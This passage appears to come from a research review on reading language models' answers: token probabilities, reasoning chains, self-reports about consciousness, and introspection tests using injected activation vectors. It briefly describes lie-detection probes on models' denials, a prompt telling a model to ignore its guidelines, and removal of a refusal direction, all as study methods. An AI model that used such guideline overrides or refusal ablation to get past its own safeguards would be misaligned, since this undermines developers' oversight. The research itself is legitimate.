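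The gap may be smaller for yes/no questions. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that, with thinking switched off, six models wrote out their reasoning least often on yes/no questions and most often on open-ended ones. Reasoning also leaves many answers unchanged. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted models after each sentence of reasoning and made them answer. Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of cases. But the tasks were factual questions, mathematics, web searches and tool selection. Reasoning could well change the answer more often on a contested moral question, where the initial probabilities may be close to even.

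An answer token measured after the reasoning ends mostly repeats what that one chain of reasoning concluded. In *When Thinking Hurts* (2026), the uncertainty in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's answer token detected its mistakes on yes/no questions about images no better than chance (AUC 0.49). The uncertainty in its reasoning did better, at 0.65. But for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, the answer token's uncertainty did help detect mistakes, with an AUC of 0.72.

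To find out how often a reasoning model would say yes, a researcher has to average over the chains it could have written. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) gives the formula, which for a yes answer is

P(yes | question) = Σ_z P(z | question) × P(yes | question, z)

where z is a chain of reasoning. The paper notes that this differs from the probability of yes without thinking. Nobody can add up every possible chain, but a random sample of K chains gives an estimate:

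P(yes | question) ≈ (1/K) Σ_k P(yes | question, z_k)

The researcher samples each chain separately at the model's normal settings, lets it finish, and reads P(yes) and P(no) where the answer begins. The researcher then averages each probability over the chains and calculates the yes share from those averages. Suppose seven of ten chains end with a yes share of 0.99 and three with 0.01, all with a valid mass near 1. The resulting yes share is 0.70. Averaging the log-odds instead would give 0.86, because log-odds give extra weight to extreme values.

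The estimate from the ten chains is also very uncertain, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Reducing that to about 5 takes 100 chains. Reading the exact probabilities is little better than counting the written answers, because nearly all the variation is between chains.

*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) also averages over sampled chains, but then raises the result to a power so that the best-supported answer gains probability. This can help on questions with a correct answer, but it would exaggerate the model's lean on a stance. For example, squaring and renormalising turns a probability of 0.70 into 0.84.

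Averages can also show where in the reasoning an answer changes. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) stopped a chain of reasoning at various points, sampled many continuations from each and recorded the final answers. In one example, 12 was the leading answer at first, but 18 overtook it later in the chain. This method lets the model finish reasoning each time, whereas Datta and colleagues cut the reasoning off, so the two can give different results even before the first word of reasoning. Sampling continuations from that point estimates what the model will eventually answer, while forcing an answer there shows what it would say without reasoning.

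### Asking for percentages

Researchers who want to match a population's opinions often skip token probabilities and ask the model to write out a distribution, such as "yes: 60%, no: 40%". *Speak vs. Know* (2026) argues that this stated distribution is closer to that of human opinion, while the log-probabilities reflect what the model itself would answer. A model could correctly state that 60% of people support a policy and still write "no" every time someone asks for its own view.

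*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of such methods. Ten tuned open-weight models answered as individual respondents in four American and German surveys, giving 32 million answers across eight methods. Stated distributions matched the surveyed groups well overall, and token probabilities often did worse. For votes in the 2025 German election, the total variation distance from the real distribution was 0.30 lower for a stated distribution than for first-token probabilities. Letting models reason first did not consistently help.

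That advantage may be smaller for yes/no questions. The German question had ten options, but on the 2016 American presidential vote, which had three, the improvement was only 0.03 and not statistically significant. Token probabilities were also unstable when Ahnert and colleagues reversed the options or replaced their names with letters. In the larger models, agreement between the versions (where 1 is perfect) was 0.27 for first-token probabilities, 0.60 for stated distributions and 0.76 for open-ended answers that the model then classified.

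*BehaviorBench* (2026) compares models with people on behavioural science tasks. Most of the general-purpose models it tested were also closer to the human distribution of answers when they stated that distribution than when researchers sampled individual answers. Models tuned on behavioural data tended to be closer when sampled. Centaur, which was fine-tuned on psychology experiments, ranked second on sampled answers and last on stated distributions. So the best way to read a model's answers depends partly on what it was trained to do.

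Describing a distribution and producing one also seem to be separate skills. *Sample What You Say* (2026) gave models, in the prompt, the exact probability with which to choose each answer to an opinion question. Llama 3.1 8B's samples still missed the target by a median of 0.10 in excess total variation distance, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's by 0.26. Further training cut this to 0.03.

A stated distribution always describes some population, even if the prompt doesn't name one. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked eight models for percentages on 144 questions from the World Values Survey. When the prompt named no country, DeepSeek-R1's answers matched the United States at 0.90 and Egypt at 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. Asking the model in Chinese to answer as someone from China raised its match with China from 0.82 to 0.88.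 Because the percentages shift with the population in the prompt, they are better evidence of what the model predicts about people than of its own stance, although Liu and colleagues call them the model's opinion distribution.

### Ratings and paragraphs

Even if the first token perfectly predicts a model's answer to a closed question, the model may take a different position when it can write freely. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with scenarios in which a government restricts a right, for example by detaining people without charge. Eleven models rated the action from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). The ratings came from the probabilities of the five digits, or from ten samples when the probabilities were unavailable. The models also answered in a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 scored on the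 same scale.

Some models gave considerably different verdicts in a paragraph than in a rating. Samway and colleagues compared the models with four computer science students on 20 of the scenarios. The students' average rating was 2.86. Llama 4 Maverick's ratings were 0.24 points higher than the students', and its paragraphs were 0.85 points higher. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings were 0.14 points higher, but its paragraphs were 0.60 points lower. Nine of the eleven models differed significantly from the students in their paragraphs, while none did in their ratings.

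Those counts overstate how close the ratings were to the students'. Mistral Medium 3 differed from the students by 0.39 points in its ratings, which was not significant, and by 0.28 points in its paragraphs, which was significant, because significance depends on how noisy the scores are as well as on the size of the gap. The average absolute gap did double, from 0.22 to 0.44 points, but four students whose own averages ranged from 2.10 to 3.60 are a weak standard for human judgement.

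The study compares two tasks, answering with a digit and answering in a paragraph, so it also doesn't show that digit probabilities fail to predict the digits models write. In a paragraph, a model can attach conditions to its verdict that a single digit can't express. *My Answer is C*, by contrast, compared two readouts of the same task. To separate the effect of the task from that of the readout, a researcher would need the token probabilities, sampled short answers and sampled paragraphs for the same questions. The format may not always matter this much. In Huang's study, ranking the dilemmas by the models' free-text decisions gave much the same order as ranking them by their balanced closed answers.

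### Choosing a readout

The safest way to find out what an assistant will tell its users is to sample full answers with the model's usual reasoning and temperature settings and classify them, with refusals and hedges as separate categories. In a large study, a researcher can do this for a subset of questions and compare the results with the yes shares. If they agree, token probabilities, which take less compute, can cover the remaining questions as long as the format stays the same. The prompts should also resemble what users write, because a match on one-word answers is not evidence of a match on paragraph-length ones.

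The best starting point for estimating how a population would answer is to ask a tuned general-purpose model what percentage would give each answer. The prompt should name the population, and the researcher should test the percentages against real survey answers before relying on them for new questions. A model tuned on human behaviour may give better estimates if the researcher samples individual answers instead.

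Neither method works well for comparing a base model with its post-trained version, because the base model may not answer at all. The most practical measure to use for both is token probabilities, with the same balanced examples in each prompt. Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities to simulate surveys, but they tested only tuned models and judged the results by how well they matched people's answers.

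However, the post-trained model may behave unusually under such a prompt. When Ariel and colleagues added five solved examples to school mathematics problems, the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. A matched comparison can therefore show how post-training changed the response to one prompt, but only a separate sample of ordinary answers can show whether users would see the same change.

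## Reading what models say about themselves

Post-training probably shapes a model's answers about itself more than its answers on most other subjects. People wrote most of the text that base models learn from, so a model learns to speak as an AI assistant largely from post-training. Also, the word "you" in a question such as "Are you conscious?" may not refer to the model.

### Who "you" is

According to Šekrst's *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback endorsed first-person claims to consciousness more strongly than models trained without it. Šekrst found the opposite when comparing four stages of OLMo 2 1B. The two results are compatible, since training moves a model towards whatever self-description its data reward.

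Šekrst asked ten questions about inner life in five contexts, sampled 25 continuations of each, and sorted them by whether they asserted or denied an inner life. The first four rows below are for a plain question followed by "A:", and the last covers all five contexts.

| OLMo 2 1B | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts | 30.0% | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| Denies | 41.2% | 44.0% | 61.2% | 58.8% |
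| Neither | 28.8% | 30.8% | 26.4% | 33.2% |
| Assertions as a share of assertions and denials | 42% | 36% | 17% | 12% |
| Speaker refers to itself as an AI | 1.8% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% |

The fourth row can be read like a yes share, and it fell mainly at the DPO stage. But the last row shows that the speaker had already changed before that stage. The base model almost never continued as an AI, and in 74% of the cases where it did so during pretraining, the prompt had asked for a story about a chatbot. On the mixture reading, the 42% therefore mostly describes human writers and characters, while the 12% describes the assistant.

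Post-training changed what the model writes as the assistant, within the chat template, but left its other text much as it was. Without the template, the final model asserted an inner life 32.4% of the time, close to the base model's 30.0%, and referred to itself as an AI in only 5.2% of continuations.

The assistant's answer also changed easily with the wording of the prompt. In a separate test, the final model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to "Are you conscious?". When Šekrst asked for one word without hedging, it denied being conscious in 15 replies and claimed to be conscious in 9. A yes/no measurement forces the same kind of short answer, so it may make this model's denial look less firm than it is in conversation. When the prompt told the model to ignore its guidelines, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 replies, while the version with only supervised fine-tuning did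 so in 3 of 25.

Šekrst also found that "As an AI language model" appears about 0.3 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a web corpus close to OLMo 2's pretraining data, and about 2,700 times per billion in the fine-tuning data. This is good evidence that the wording of the denials came from fine-tuning. DeTure (2026) tested 115 commercially available models and also argues, in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, that developers train models to deny consciousness. However, tests of finished models cannot show which stage of training is responsible.

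Post-training can teach models to make some claims about themselves as well as to deny others. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, gave a 48-item questionnaire to 67 base models and their post-trained versions. Agreement with statements about warmth, absorption and meaning, such as taking joy in little things, rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement with statements about distress, loss of control and ambition for power rose by only 0.04 on average, but changes in individual pairs ranged from a fall of 0.39 to a rise of 0.41. Anyone who asked only about distress could conclude that post-training encourages such claims or suppresses them, depending on which developer's models they tested. As Šekrst points out, the base models could answer only with numbers on the scale, so the results do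 not show how often they would have answered at all.

### Sentience questions and their negations

The most thorough yes/no test of self-reported sentience covers only post-trained models. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) wrote 51 general questions about sentience, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?". They asked each question about "you", about large language models and about humans, and also asked its negation ("Is it true that you do not have subjective experiences?"). The eight models came from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and GPT-OSS families and had between 0.6 billion and 120 billion parameters. A system prompt told them to answer only yes or no.

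The table gives the average probability of "Yes" for three of the models, of which only GPT-OSS reasoned before answering. The last two columns give the stance and bias calculated from these averages with the paired method, assuming that the probabilities of yes and no sum to nearly 1. A positive stance means the model attributes sentience, and a negative bias means it favours the word "no".

| Model | Subject | P(yes), assertion | P(yes), negation | Stance | Bias |
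|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Humans | 0.97 | 0.10 | +0.87 | +0.07 |
| | Language models | 0.08 | 0.87 | −0.79 | −0.05 |
| | "You" | 0.12 | 0.76 | −0.64 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Humans | 0.96 | 0.25 | +0.71 | +0.21 |
| | Language models | 0.18 | 0.82 | −0.64 | 0.00 |
| | "You" | 0.22 | 0.82 | −0.60 | +0.04 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Humans | 0.87 | 0.06 | +0.81 | −0.07 |
| | Language models | 0.05 | 0.82 | −0.77 | −0.13 |
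| | "You" | 0.09 | 0.81 | −0.72 | −0.10 |

The models mostly answered yes to the negations, where yes meant that they are not sentient, so a preference for the word "no" is not the main reason for these denials. Their answers to the questions about humans show that they could handle the subject and the negation reasonably well.

Looking only at the assertion would have hidden a real difference between the models. With reasoning turned off, GPT-OSS-20B gave "Yes" a probability of 0.23 when asked whether it was sentient, almost the same as Llama's 0.22. But on the negations it gave 0.48, compared with Llama's 0.82. GPT-OSS-20B's stance was therefore only −0.25, with a bias towards "no" of −0.29.

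Comparing assertions with their negations also changes how to interpret a result that looks like a claim of sentience. Earlier research had found that models report experiences more often after a prompt that tells them to focus on their own focus. When Kaiser and Enderby used a similar prompt, P(yes) rose to 0.31 for Qwen and 0.45 for Llama on the assertions about "you", and fell to 0.31 and 0.47 on the negations. The models now answered both wordings almost identically, so the prompt had left them with no clear stance in either direction. It also weakened their attribution of sentience to humans, from +0.87 to +0.48 for Qwen and from +0.71 to +0.32 for Llama.

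Some errors remain even with negations. Qwen3-32B gave "Yes" a probability of only 0.007 when asked whether it was true that there is no inner life to its thinking, although it had called AI systems "definitely NOT conscious" in its reasoning. It had apparently lost track of the negation. Mistakes like this move the measured stance towards zero, so the models may deny sentience more firmly than the table shows.

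The word "you" also caused problems in these post-trained models. On 49 questions about hearing, touch and other senses apart from sight, Llama 3.1 70B gave "Yes" an average probability of 0.58 when the questions were about "you" and 0.12 when they were about language models. In their reasoning, the other two models often interpreted such questions as being about the user or people in general. Asking about language models as well as "you" is an easy way to catch this misreading.

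Answers from the smallest models need particularly careful interpretation. P(yes) on the assertions about "you" fell from 0.59 in the 0.6B Qwen model to 0.05 in the 32B one with reasoning turned on, which looks like a denial that strengthens with size. Llama 3.2 3B had a P(yes) of just 0.06 despite its small size, but its P(yes) was also only about 0.30 on whether humans are sentient, so the 0.06 is weak evidence of its stance on itself.

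### Whether the denials are sincere

Kaiser and Enderby also tested whether the models were lying. They trained classifiers to predict the true answer to a question from the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing the text. The simplest was a logistic regression:

P(true answer is yes) = σ(α + β · a)

Here a is the list of activations at the end of the question, α and β are fitted to questions with known answers, and σ turns log-odds into a probability. If the model always answered the training questions truthfully, the classifier could learn to predict the model's output instead of the truth. The training set therefore included cases where the two should differ. In some, the system prompt told the model to always say yes or always say no. Others were questions about whether the model knew how to make drugs or weapons, on the assumption that it does know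 but post-training pushes it to deny this.

The logistic regression passed two tests. Its average probability that Qwen3-32B is sentient stayed below 0.25 when the system prompt forced the model to say yes to everything. It also gave a probability close to 1 that Qwen knew about fraud and hacking when Qwen denied it, although neither subject was in the training set. Two other types of classifier did worse. With one of them, the probability of sentience rose from about 0.15 to 0.79 under the forced yes, largely following the output.

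On the ordinary sentience questions, the logistic regression mostly agreed with the models. On the questions about "you", it gave 0.07 for Qwen's assertions and 0.65 for its negations, and 0.20 and 0.87 for Llama's. The two weaker classifiers gave Qwen's negations less than 0.5 on average, which conflicts with Qwen's answers, but these classifiers had failed the forced-yes test. Kaiser and Enderby therefore found no clear evidence that the denials are untruthful.

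Post-training can produce a denial even if the denial is sincere. At best, the classifier shows whether an answer matches what the model internally represents as true, and post-training could have changed that representation along with the answer. To find out, researchers would need to ask base versions of the models the same questions and train classifiers on them too. Published policies are a poor substitute for this test. OpenAI's general guidelines ask its models not to take a definite position on their own consciousness, yet the GPT-OSS models strongly deny being conscious, though Kaiser and Enderby note that the guidelines may not apply to them.

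### A question about the model with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct answer to "Are you conscious?", but researchers can know the correct answer to a question about a model's internal state if they change that state themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this by adding a vector for a concept to a model's activations. To get the vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one. On injection trials, Lindsey added a multiple of the vector at one layer while the model processed the question and wrote its answer.

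The basic score is the rate of true detections minus the rate of false ones. A model that answers yes equally often with and without an injection scores zero, even if it answers yes most of the time. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of injection trials. None of the production Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

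This score removes a fixed preference for an answer word, but it can't remove a preference that the injection itself creates. Adding a large vector could make "yes" more likely after any question at all. The remedy is to inject the same vectors while asking control questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. For any question q, the shift is

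Δ(q) = [logit(yes) − logit(no)] with injection − [logit(yes) − logit(no)] without injection

and the evidence of detection is

net signal = Δ(detection question) − Δ(control questions)

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) applied this to the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B and found no net signal. Without injection, the logit difference on the detection question was −3.96. The strongest injection at the first layer raised it by 3.19, giving an apparent detection accuracy of 97.3%. But the same injection raised the difference on the control questions by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999, and the average net signal was −0.01.

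The 97.3% is also misleading because any rise above the baseline counts as a detection. An increase of 3.19 brought the logit difference only to −0.77, which moved the yes share from about 2% to 32%, so "no" was still more likely.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) reports the same result for the same model, so it isn't independent confirmation. Both papers avoid the yes bias by asking the model which of several sentences received the injection. Moving the injection through every position cancels any preference for a particular number. Llama 3.1 8B picked the right sentence out of ten up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The model therefore had some usable information about the injection, even though its yes/no answers showed none.

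That information may not amount to introspection. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that models could not reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matched change to their input. The models may only be detecting that something is unusual.

### Why the larger models look different

Lindsey ran the control questions on Claude Opus 4.1 and found no increase in affirmative answers. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found little general bias towards yes in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of the coherent injection trials, depending on the layer, and neither model reported one when there was none. The contrast with Llama 3.1 8B may be due to model size or to the measurement, since Hahami and colleagues compared logits while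 Lindsey counted written answers.

Easy control questions can hide a general push towards yes when results are reported as counted answers or probabilities, just as firm stances hide a response bias. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), an injection raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%, or by about 4.4 in log-odds, with the most helpful prompt for this version of the question. If a control question started with a yes probability of 0.001%, the same push would raise it to only 0.08%, which would look like no effect. The probabilities on the paper's obvious yes and no questions shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, but such small shifts are weak evidence against a general push.

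The ambiguous questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are a better test. A push of 4.4 would take such a question from 50% to about 99%, but the average probability moved by at most 8 points. On questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the shift reached 25.8 points. A general push can't fully explain the effect on the detection question, but injections clearly also affect other answers when the model is unsure.

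Lederman and Mahowald compared the ratio of yes to no at intermediate layers, which is stronger evidence than a count of answers, and found that injection lowered it on plain questions whose answer is no. But they did find a bias toward yes specific to the prompt when they kept the story about a researcher and injections and changed only the final question. At one of the settings where detection was most credible, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many other layers, it said yes about another model's injections as often as about its own.

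Good control questions should therefore share the unusual setting of the detection question and start at similar log-odds. At the more credible layers, Qwen still reported injected thoughts more often than it agreed with any of these false claims, so some detection remained after the stricter controls. The detection was vague, and 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses about the injected word were "apple".

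Random vectors can serve as a further control, but matching their length to the concept vector is not enough. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that vectors of the same length can damage the model's processing by different amounts.

### What changes between training stages

Lindsey found that base models reported injections fairly often when there were none, and that no base model scored above zero. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that the base version of Gemma3-27B reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and about 40% of trials with one. The official post-trained version scored +38.2 points, with no false detections.

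The base model's 42.3% may have little to do with its internal state. According to the prompt, half of the trials contain an injection, so in a plausible transcript of the experiment, the AI would say yes about half the time.

A stronger preference for "no" could explain why false detections disappeared after post-training, but not why the score became positive. If an injection doesn't change the log-odds of yes, then lowering those log-odds through post-training reduces true and false detections equally, and the score stays at zero. The base model's false-detection rate was also 42%, which is in the range where an effect is easiest to see. An injection that raised the log-odds of yes by just 1 would have produced a detection rate of 67%.

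Macar and colleagues tested the released versions of OLMo-3.1-32B to find the stage responsible. They then took the supervised fine-tuned version and trained it in several ways, using the same 5,000 preference pairs each time.

| OLMo-3.1-32B | True minus false detections, in points |
|---|---|
| Official version after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Official version after DPO | +9.8 |
| Fine-tuned version plus DPO | +14.4 |
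| Fine-tuned version plus more fine-tuning on the preferred responses | −13.5 |
| Fine-tuned version plus DPO with randomly swapped preferences | +0.6 |
| Fine-tuned version plus DPO with all preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Base model plus DPO, without supervised fine-tuning | +8.4 |

Training on the preferred responses alone did not help, so the ability to detect injections seems to come from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses. The subject of the pairs mattered less. Multilingual pairs alone gave +14.9, general pairs +11.9, and safety pairs +3.8. The models therefore probably did not learn to detect injections by imitating examples of introspection.

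The negative scores are harder to interpret. A language model judged the written answers and counted incoherent ones as no detection. If injections made some answers incoherent, they would lower the rate of true detections even in a model that otherwise said yes equally often with and without injections. A score of −11.5 may therefore mean that the model detected nothing, rather than that injections made it less inclined to say yes.

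DPO is also not the whole explanation. When Macar and colleagues applied it to the base Gemma model, the best score was +4.6, far below the official version's +38.2. With OLMo, the score was +14.4 when DPO's penalty strength β was 0.1 and −0.3 when it was 0.5.

### Suppressed, created or made readable

These comparisons suggest that post-training creates much of the ability to report injections, at least in OLMo and Gemma. Macar and colleagues also traced detection in post-trained Gemma to internal features that produce "no" by default and switch off when an injection disturbs the activations. They did not find this mechanism in the base model.

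But post-training also seems to suppress the reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations, true detections at a moderate injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false ones rose from 0% to 7.3%. They also used DPO to train five post-trained models to prefer responses that affirm internal states. This generally increased true detections while false ones stayed near zero. When they instead trained the models to sound emotional, false detections rose sharply.

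The refusal result may show only that the model became more likely to say yes in general. True detections rose by about 2.7 in log-odds. If the false-detection rate was initially 0.5%, which a small sample could record as zero, the same increase would raise it to about 7%. In that case, removing the refusal direction could have left the model's sensitivity to injections unchanged and only taken away a preference for "no" that had hidden that sensitivity.

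Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results don't fit such a simple account. They injected the concept only while the model processed an earlier turn, then asked about it with the prefill "The answer is". With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, so sampled answers were still almost always "no". With the injection and a document explaining how a language model could access its earlier states, the probability reached 39.9%. The injection's effect on the log-odds of "yes" grew from about 0.4 without the document to 4.4 with it. That effect would have stayed the same if the document had only removed a fixed preference for "no", so the document made the answer depend more strongly on the injection.

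Information about an injection seems to be present in the model even when the answer is no. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the activations at intermediate layers into token probabilities, as if each layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% a few layers before the end, then dropped sharply in the final two or three. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar late drop in their two larger models. Post-training might cause the drop, but so might a pattern learned in pretraining, where few texts show an AI reporting on its activations. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues list both explanations but did not test either one or run a base version of the model.

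No single prompt brings out the reports in every model. In Llama 3.3 70B, the same document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected by chance. A single "no" to the detection question is therefore poor evidence that a model has no information about an injection.

Researchers can also train such an ability into a model. When Hahami and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model to identify which of ten sentences contained an injection, its average accuracy rose from 9.6% to 60.6%.

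For sentience, it is much harder to tell suppression from creation. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) found in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* that removing the refusal direction made post-trained models attribute more mind to themselves, but also to animals, chatbots and other technology. Removing it could have released a suppressed self-report or made the models readier to attribute minds to things in general, and there are no trials with a known answer to decide between these explanations. Putting Kaiser and Enderby's paired questions to every released stage of OLMo, with and without the chat template, could at least show when the denials appear.
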